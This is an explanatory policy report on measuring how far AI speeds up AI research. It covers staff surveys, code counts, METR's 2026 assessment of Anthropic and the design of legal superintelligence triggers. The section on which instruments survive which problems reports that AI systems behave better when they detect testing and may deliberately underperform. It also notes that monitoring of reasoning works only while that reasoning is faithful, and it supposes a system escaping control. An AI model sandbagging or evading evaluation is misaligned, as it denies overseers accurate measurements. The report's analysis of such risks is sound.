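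Estimates of uplift can be too high because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build a polished display of experimental results in an hour, when it would have taken 12 hours by hand, which looks like a 12-fold uplift. But if the researcher would never have spent more than half an hour on the display, it was worth less than the hour it took.

Respondents may also interpret the question differently. Cotra, who works at METR, stresses that an uplift of 10 means doing everything ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten researchers instead of one. In the growth model with λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers achieve only about 3.2 times as much. If some staff imagine a larger team and others imagine everyone working faster, an answer of 10 could describe effects that differ about threefold.

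METR's investigation inside Anthropic found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and Cotra worked backwards from this finding to check the survey figure. Part of normal progress comes from more computing power, so software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour uplift would have to be the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9. Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

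The result is close to 12, but Cotra calls it very uncertain. Staff who know their company is close to a threshold may also slant their answers, and a regulator could not tell whether they had. Surveys are more useful for detecting change, as long as the same people answer the same question every few months.

### Counting code

Companies already record how much code their staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, on average, each Anthropic contributor merged 8 times as much code per day as in a baseline period before 2025. The figure is a mean, so a few heavy users of AI could account for much of the rise.

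Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents, though some colleagues disagree with the answer. Kwa treats research as the product of code and everything else, and starts with a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = C^α × N^(1−α)

C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting them. The exponent α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. Kwa assumes that AI does not help with the other work. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

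An obvious objection is that extra code may be worth little if researchers can't interpret results any faster. Kwa therefore tried the formula that Whitfill and Wu used for labour and compute, with σ now measuring how easily coding can replace other research work. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in the most productive way. With α at one half and code output up eightfold, the formula gives these results:

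| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in writing code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift is about the same whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code.

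The estimate is much more sensitive to α, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30 per cent and 4.3 if it was 70 per cent. Making the estimate therefore requires the same records of pre-AI time use as an uplift threshold does.

The other weakness is that a line of code written by AI may do less than a line written by a person. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who used AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable work. If AI code at Anthropic takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagreed, thought the increase might be only 2.5-fold once low-value code was also excluded, which gives an uplift of 1.6.

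Kwa replies to the concern about wordiness that output per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so a change in style probably explains little of it. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

Converting an uplift into a pace of progress requires further assumptions. Kwa uses a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up is roughly the uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the same formula, the uplift of 12 that staff reported in November would make progress almost four times as fast, which is twice what METR found. Either the staff were too optimistic or the formula gives labour too much weight, and code counts can't show which.

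A code count would also stop working soon after a law adopted it, because a company could lower the figure by asking its agents to write shorter programs.

### How much of the work AI leads

The share of work that AI leads is closer to what a research trigger is meant to track. Anthropic reported a share of 26 per cent for August 2026, but any such figure changes when staff split up tasks or use cheap agents to add minor ones.

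OpenAI has published a figure that sounds similar but measures how long agents run. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so this comes to about 25 hours of running time for each day that a person worked. Fortune (2026) wrongly reported this as more than three days of "research output".

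The agents' running time could correspond to very different amounts of research. If an hour of an agent's time were worth a tenth of an hour of a researcher's, 3.1 agent-workdays would raise total output by 31 per cent. If it were worth two hours, output would be about seven times as high. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000, but spending doesn't show how much research was done either, because it would include the cost of agents stuck in loops.

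OpenAI's other measures are more informative. It sorted its agents' output by type of research work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Use had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

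The rate of intervention would suit a regulator well because it shows whether people still contribute to the work, and it should fall towards zero as research becomes automated. But it can also fall because busy researchers stop checking. The classifier is also a weak point because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include the open-ended ones where agents do worst. An outside body would want to grade a sample by hand.

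### Capability indices

Unlike these measures, an index can show how fast AI itself is improving. It combines many tests into one score, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Anthropic keeps an internal version, and the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes OpenAI's own version.

An index detects acceleration late. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and its index has been rising by 15 points a year when the pace doubles to 30. The first model after the change scores 3.75 points above the old trend, but that might be because it is larger than usual, and the same might be true of the next model. The new trend becomes clear only with the third or fourth model, nine months to a year after the change. By then the company has made as much progress as it would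 have made in 18 months to two years at the old rate. The delay is longer if measured from when AI began to speed up the research, because today's research shows up only in later models.

The data points can also fit more than one explanation. In METR's investigation, the estimate of about two had an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the same scores fit a one-off jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A legal threshold of two would be met under one explanation but not the other.

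A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows whether the points on an index are of equal size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has the equal units that a thermometer has. If three models built a year apart score 100, 110 and 130, the pace of progress seems to have doubled. Another scale that ranks them in the same order might give 100, 115 and 130, which would show no change in pace. A statute can address the legal side of this problem by naming one index and fixing its method in advance, but that choice will still partly determine the result.

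An index is also limited by the tests it includes. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Progress on another test had not accelerated, though the earlier data covered only about a year, too little to detect a change reliably. A trigger based on such an index might respond mainly to progress on verifiable tasks.

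### Which instruments survive which problems

Saturation is one of three problems that affect the whole set. Another is deliberate underperformance, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. METR's 2026 progress report says that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better during tests, and that capable models may also underperform deliberately on tests of ability. If a model underperformed on tests of research skill, the trigger would not apply when it should.

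Evaluators have some defences against misleading results. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI review the model's reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance and concluded that such underperformance was unlikely (*Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to show that the results were not misleading. The review works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and the checklist works only if the company answers accurately.

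The third problem is that these measurements depend on company data. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports a deeper investigation, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

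| Instrument | Still works when models solve the hardest tasks? | Still works if a model holds back on tests? | Works without company data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task tests | No | No | Yes, for released models |
| Judgement tests | For longer, with graded scores | No | Yes, for released models |
| Controlled trials | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for released models |
| Staff surveys | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Code counts | Yes | Mostly | No |
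| Share of work led by AI | Until the share nears 100% | Mostly | No |
| Capability index | No | No | Yes, for released models |

Apart from controlled trials, the measures that outsiders can run alone are the ones a model could defeat by holding back. Measures taken from daily work are harder for a model to distort, because it would have to hold back in the work itself and would then be less useful for research, but they are easy for a company to distort. A regulator therefore needs both kinds and should investigate when they disagree. If a model failed the regulator's projects while the company's logs showed it completing similar ones, either the model was holding back or the tests were bad.

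### A combination for an outside body

METR already combines sources of evidence on a small scale. In September, it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 using its own tests, a company questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. A public body with legal powers could go further by using four measures together.

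- **Secret research projects.** The regulator gives the company's strongest AI systems, with the company's own tools, projects that other researchers have finished but not published. Experts grade the results on a scale. Because the projects are already complete, the regulator can take the human times from records instead of paying people to repeat the work.
- **A trial by project.** The company enters every new project in a few teams, so staff can't withhold the ones where AI would help most. The regulator randomly restricts half of them to the AI models of a year earlier and compares how long the projects take. Timing whole projects avoids the problem of agents working in parallel.
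- **A sample of agent records.** Inspectors draw sessions at random and count how often people intervened and whether it improved the result.
- **A fixed index.** The regulator scores every major internal model, including unreleased ones, when its training ends.

Surveys and code counts are easy enough to collect every month. The regulator should not use them to decide whether a company has crossed the threshold, but could run the full set of measurements early if either rises suddenly.

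The main drawback is how much access the regulator would need: the company's best unreleased models, their raw reasoning, records of research sessions, figures for staff and computing power, and the right to publish its conclusions without the company's approval. Holding this material would make the regulator an attractive target for spies. The trial would also slow some of the company's research for months, which the company would resist more than any other requirement. If lawmakers dropped the trial, the regulator would lose its only direct measure of how much the current AI adds to research.

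Even with this access, the error would be large. Suppose the regulator sets 20 secret projects and the AI completes 10. That result is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 28 to 72 per cent, so the regulator could not be sure whether the AI met a threshold of one half. The regulator would need nearly 100 projects to narrow the range to 10 percentage points either way. The trial has a similar problem, because if projects typically differ in length by a factor of two, comparing 20 projects with another 20 would measure the speed-up only to within a factor of about 1.5. The set of projects would also go out of date, however many it contained.

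METR's interval for the pace of progress at Anthropic was also about a factor of 1.5 either way, despite unusually deep access. With an error that size, lawmakers have to decide whether the burden of proof falls on the regulator or the company. If the regulator had to be confident that the pace had doubled, the trigger would apply only at a measured multiplier of about 3 or more. If the company had to show that the pace had not doubled, the trigger would apply from about 1.3.

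## Applying a threshold in practice at Anthropic in 2026

During 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed a research threshold it had set for itself. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning sign if automated research is a plausible cause. No regulator took part, but the company and its outside reviewers faced many of the questions a legal trigger would raise, including what to compare the current pace with and how much of the evidence to publish. Anthropic said in February that it had not crossed the threshold, then said on 10 November that it had.

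### The February report

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, in AI or any other field, as very low. The strongest model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the evidence was private, including the company's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

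In May METR published its criticism that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey gave little information about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Even if the company had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said the model could not do the work, as many as a sixth of its researchers might have thought it could.

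A more serious problem was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. By that reasoning, a company could keep reporting very low risk while its pace of progress doubled.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because by May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It could make this check because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months, and the check would not have worked for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

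### The August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. The report rates the risk from automated research as low, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But Anthropic's best task tests had saturated, which removed one of its reasons for confidence. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, although Anthropic still thought it had not reached a doubling.

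In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

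The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not have guessed how close that estimate was to the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any measurement of this kind, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A statute could require companies to report their central estimate and its range, as well as whether they believe they have crossed the threshold.

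METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, the last date the August report covers, was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which a company can cross well before its models become dangerous.

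METR could write this review because Anthropic had given it access for a broader investigation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's report but had not used it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists outside review among the measures the company plans for models past the threshold, and describes it more generally as an aim. A legal trigger should require outside review before the threshold, because review is most useful while a company still maintains that it has not crossed it.

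### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published its main assessment on the same day as the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

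The team also saw scores for unreleased models, though it did not ask to try those models itself. Brinsa says one of the most useful pieces of information in the assessment was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Adding the recent internal models made that explanation less plausible and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator that scored only released models would have had a lower estimate and a weaker case.

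### Estimates on both sides of the line

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for error in each model's score but not for choices about how to analyse the scores, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR's alternatives gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

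The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be the misleading figure.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
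|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | At least 1.5 |
| Index, before METR added recent internal models | About 1.7 |
| Index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

If the threshold of 2 is read literally, every central estimate from a single measure falls below it. METR's overall judgement is slightly higher because it also drew on non-public evidence. The main analysis gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2, so whichever side bore the burden of proof would have lost in court.

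The result also depends on the baseline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Cotra said the comparison was with the previous 12 months. METR's baseline was the 19 months before October 2025. Anthropic's policy is stricter, because it also requires the pace to be double the company's fastest sustained rate.

If that rate was 25 per cent higher than Anthropic's average over METR's baseline, the 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons the true acceleration might be lower than its estimate. Lawmakers could limit this dispute by having the regulator publish each company's baseline rate before the later scores come in.

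### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure about the 80 per cent figure.

The interviews supported more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had not agreed on how much AI had contributed. AI could not yet make major advances on its own in the parts of training that matter most, though researchers reported early signs that it might.

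METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers two possible causes of this kind for the jump in Anthropic's scores, catching up with competitors or a one-off increase in computing power. If the pace doubled before AI became the main reason for it, Anthropic crossed the threshold on the later date, which a regulator could not find from an index alone.

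On 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) challenged the 80 per cent figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that AI's share was below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument was about the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, most of their extra ideas will go untested unless they also get several times as many chips. The company therefore has a strong incentive to provide those chips, which then account for some of the faster progress.

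This argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of how it used its chips. A check on how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety might have helped. Anthropic agreed to one but stopped it before METR had reached any conclusion.

If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. If AI caused less than half of the increase, the figure is below 1.5. Either case could meet Anthropic's threshold, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A law that required AI alone to double the pace would not apply in either case.

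Tadepalli's argument also exposes a gap in the policy's wording, which lists compute among the "other factors" that do not count as automation. A company may buy extra chips precisely because AI has given its researchers more ideas to test, and lawyers could reasonably attribute the resulting progress to either the AI or the chips. A drafter should specify how to treat such chips. Counting them as part of the effect of automation seems better, because otherwise a company could weaken the case against itself by buying more of them.

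### From doubled progress to labour uplift

Cotra published the estimate of a roughly tenfold labour uplift the day after METR's assessment appeared, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The estimate rests on three assumptions.

The first assumption is that training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so all the extra progress had to come from better software. In the policy's example, software efficiency then has to rise 27-fold in a year instead of tripling, which equals three years of normal software progress. If compute normally contributed a third of progress instead of half, software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as usual. Cotra thought a software speedup of 2.5 to 3 times was reasonable, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it were uncertain.

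The next assumption concerns what produces better software. Cotra treated labour and experiment compute as equally important:

speed of software progress = (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

Labour and experiment compute are both measured relative to their normal trends. If experiment compute stays on trend, the uplift in labour has to equal the square of the software speed-up, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.

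The last assumption is that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which is why Cotra raised the estimate to about 10. The growth model described earlier shows how large this adjustment could be. Suppose software has improved 2.5 times as fast as usual for four months, with λ and β both at 0.5. Efficiency has then risen 2.5-fold instead of the usual 1.44-fold, so it is 1.73 times as high as it would have been. With these values, labour has to rise by the same factor to make up for the harder ideas, so the uplift needed is 2.5² × 1.73, or about 11. After eight months it would be about 19, so the uplift needed depends heavily on when AI began to speed up progress.

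The middle step is just as sensitive. The table shows the uplift needed at the start of an acceleration, before ideas become harder to find.

| Assumption about research | Software 2 times as fast | Software 2.5 times as fast | Software 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, experiment compute on trend | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Labour weighted 0.55, experiment compute on trend | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
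| Equal weights, experiment compute rises as much as labour | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The first row is Cotra's. The second uses the weights that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed. Kwa (2026) had already guessed in July that doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. The third row applies Tadepalli's point to Cotra's formula. If Anthropic gave its researchers chips in proportion to their new productivity, an uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough.

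Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 12 in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Its closeness to Cotra's figure therefore does little to show which row is right. A drafter can't convert a doubling of progress into an uplift threshold, or the reverse, without knowing how much experiment compute the company has added.

### What Anthropic redacted

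METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the removed information. It used that right to report that most of the evidence it had found most informative was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

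The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Tadepalli could therefore argue that 80 per cent was too high, but could not examine how METR had arrived at it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders have to take that finding on trust, although it matters a great deal for deciding how urgent a ban is.

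Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the argument, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Publication would still have let other specialists try to interpret the evidence.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it has some merit, since a research trigger exists because automated research may be dangerous, and publishing a working method for it would spread the danger.

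The same argument does not justify keeping the evidence from a regulator, who could study it in confidence and publish only the conclusions. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to see the full report and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic for what it knew. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers have made an adequate case for safety.

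METR was in a weaker position than a regulator would be. It depended on Anthropic's consent, and it acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. A public body would often face the same conflict of interest, because the laboratories would like to hire most people who can judge this evidence.

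### The declaration and the delay

In the same week that METR published its assessment, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in its current ones. The policy permits this, and it let Anthropic make the declaration without conceding that its August statement had been wrong or that the July models had met the threshold.

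A law would need to specify more clearly which date counts. If duties began when the company crossed the threshold, the regulator might claim that this happened in July, while the company said November. If duties began when the company declared the crossing, that dispute would not arise, but the company would benefit from delaying its declaration.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, 118 days after 15 July, the date of the models that METR thought had plausibly crossed it. At twice the old pace, those nearly four months would bring nearly eight months' worth of progress. The August report appeared 30 days after 15 July, METR's verdict on it followed 83 days later, and Anthropic's declaration came only five days after that.

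Most of the delay came between Anthropic's report and the outside verdict on it. METR began work two days before the August report appeared, and had to obtain and understand the data and agree on what it could publish. A regulator that already held the data and updated its analysis with each new model might need only weeks.

But the delay is much longer if measured from October 2025, when the trend in the index changed. The declaration came 13 months later, after about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the first few scores above the trend could have been a one-off jump, and AI may not yet have been the main cause.

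Acting on expected progress could shorten this kind of delay, but only if the forecasts are accurate. Greenblatt, one of the better-informed outsiders, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. A regulator relying on that forecast would have had no reason to act before METR published its findings.

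## Choosing between a research trigger and a breadth test

When Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its research threshold, its models still fell short of people at many kinds of work. A legal research trigger might already have applied to the company, whereas a breadth test might not have applied for years. A legislature could also combine the two, so that the ban takes effect when a system meets either test.

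This comparison uses the model clause as the research trigger. The clause applies if AI could complete at least half of the regulator's reference projects, or if automated research has helped to double the pace of progress. For the breadth test, the comparison assumes that a system has to beat the best human at 95 of 100 cognitive tasks chosen by the regulator.

### Three invented systems

The specialist is superb at AI research but weak at other work. It completes 90 per cent of the reference projects, but it beats the best human at only 60 of the 100 tasks and could not run an office.

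The generalist beats the best human at 97 of 100 tasks. AI research is one of the three it fails, and it completes only a fifth of the reference projects.

The assistant writes code and checks experiments, so its laboratory progresses 1.3 times as fast. It completes a tenth of the reference projects and beats the best human at 30 tasks.

| System | Research trigger | Breadth test | Either test |
|---|---|---|---|
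| Specialist | Meets it now | Meets it when its gaps close | Meets it now |
| Generalist | Does not meet it | Meets it now | Meets it now |
| Assistant | Does not meet it, unless the regulator overestimates the speed-up | Does not meet it | Same as the research trigger |

With only a breadth test, the specialist's developer could set thousands of copies to work fixing the specialist's weaknesses, and the ban would begin only when few weaknesses were left. If the weaknesses proved hard to fix, this delay would do no harm and the public would keep a useful system. A research trigger would stop the specialist at once, which would be a mistake if the specialist was never going to become generally superior.

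With only a research trigger, the law would not apply to the generalist, even if it could out-plan any army or break into any bank. This is the most serious error in the table, since the generalist is close to what people mean by superintelligence. Something like the generalist would come first if AI automated AI research only after most other work, as Erdil and Barnett argued it may. The case may still sound contrived, because most of the skills that make a good AI researcher would be on any list of cognitive tasks. A breadth test that required superiority at *all* tasks would also miss the generalist, because AI research is a cognitive task.

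Neither rule should apply to the assistant, but the regulator can only estimate the speed-up. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, as in METR's study of Anthropic, and we treat that as a 95 per cent range, the risk of a false alarm depends on how large a measured speed-up the law requires.

| Measured speed-up required | Chance of stopping the assistant by mistake | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
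|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (company must disprove a doubling) | 50% | 98% |
| 2 (best estimate decides) | 2% | 50% |
| 3 (regulator must prove a doubling) | Under 0.1% | 2.5% |

The law stops a harmless assistant half the time if the company bears the burden of proof, and misses nearly every real doubling if the regulator does. Deciding by the best estimate is a tolerable compromise, particularly if the regulator repeats the measurement with each new model. A rule that either test can trigger has all the false alarms of the research trigger, plus any from the breadth test.

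### How much warning each rule gives

One former researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that red lines set too early could hold back beneficial work, while those set too late would be useless when people needed them. Whether a research trigger is early or late depends on this sum:

usable lead time = months from the research trigger to general superiority − detection delay − enforcement delay

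Anthropic made its declaration nearly four months after the date of the models that had plausibly crossed the threshold. If it took another three months for the regulator to issue an order and the company to comply, the total delay would be nearly seven months. Three months is optimistic if the company goes to court.

The table applies this delay to the specialist, assuming it becomes generally superior 6, 18 or 60 months after it meets the research trigger. General superiority here means beating people at 95 tasks, so a breadth test set at that level gives no warning, while one set at 80 tasks gives some. The calculation assumes the specialist's gaps close at an even rate. If the hardest gaps take longest to close, the 80-task test gives more warning than the table shows.

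| Rule | 6 months | 18 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research trigger | −1 | 11 | 53 |
| Breadth test at 80 tasks | −4 | 1 | 19 |
| Breadth test at 95 tasks | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A negative figure means that the ban takes effect after the system has become generally superior. In the six-month case, the research trigger is therefore no use. The ban takes effect one month late instead of seven, and a month may be long enough for the system to put itself beyond anyone's control. Only a faster regulator would help. If detection and enforcement took two months in total, the ban would take effect four months before general superiority.

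The research trigger is most useful in the 18-month case. It stops development with 11 months to spare, while the lower breadth test leaves one month and the higher one fails. But this advantage depends on the regulator recognising the change quickly. If that took 13 months, the time between the first shift in Anthropic's trend and the company's declaration, only two months would remain.

In the 60-month case, the research trigger would start the ban too soon. A positive figure is a safety margin, but it is also the number of months of development lost by banning earlier than necessary. Stopping the specialist 53 months early would deprive people of more than four years of better systems, none of which would be generally superior. The lower breadth test would still leave a 19-month margin.

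Supporters of a ban tend to expect one of the shorter gaps. In a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote that automated research might produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years". But Lifland's adjusted odds leave a 40 per cent chance that superintelligence takes more than three years, though they start from fully automated coding and so match the trigger only roughly. So even a forecaster who takes fast progress seriously sees a substantial chance that a research trigger would apply years early.

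A national law also would not stop foreign competitors. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That company would then reach general superiority about six months after the American company would have, so the American ban would delay general superiority by only six months unless the government used the time to negotiate an agreement.

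### Testing and evasion

The best argument for the research trigger, apart from its timing, is that the regulator has only one domain to test. About 100 research projects would give a usable estimate of how much AI research a system can do. A breadth test that ran each of 100 tasks 20 times would need 2,000 trials, and the regulator would have to find the best human at each task for comparison.

Errors also add up across so many tasks. Suppose a superintelligence is better than every human at all 100 tasks, but each result has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a human ahead. The system would then have only a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing superior at all 100. If the law required 95, the chance would be about 62 per cent, and if it required 90, about 99 per cent. A breadth test therefore has to set its threshold well below the full number of tasks to reliably catch even the systems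 it clearly should cover.

A company could also escape a breadth test by leaving its system weak at unrelated tasks. If the law required 95 of the 100 tasks, the company could decline to train its system on poker, musical composition and four others. The system would fail the test but might be as dangerous as one that passed. Avoiding a research trigger this way would mean giving up automated research, which is probably what the company most wants from the system.

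*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas of the bill they introduced in September 2026, addresses this kind of evasion. As summarized there, the ban also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited abilities. Under that wording, leaving out poker would not help a company that could add it in a week. But the regulator would have to predict what a modification would achieve, and a company could reasonably dispute the prediction.

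Neither trigger is easy to apply to systems that companies keep to themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Secrecy would hinder a breadth test less at first, because companies sell general-purpose systems that outsiders can test. That advantage would disappear once a company had a reason to hide a broadly superhuman system.

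### Banning systems that are not superintelligent

The main objection to a research trigger is that it bans a system for what it might lead to. The Sanders–Casar bill is a far-reaching example. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would prohibit any system that displays even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among the others the ability to deceive humans and the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

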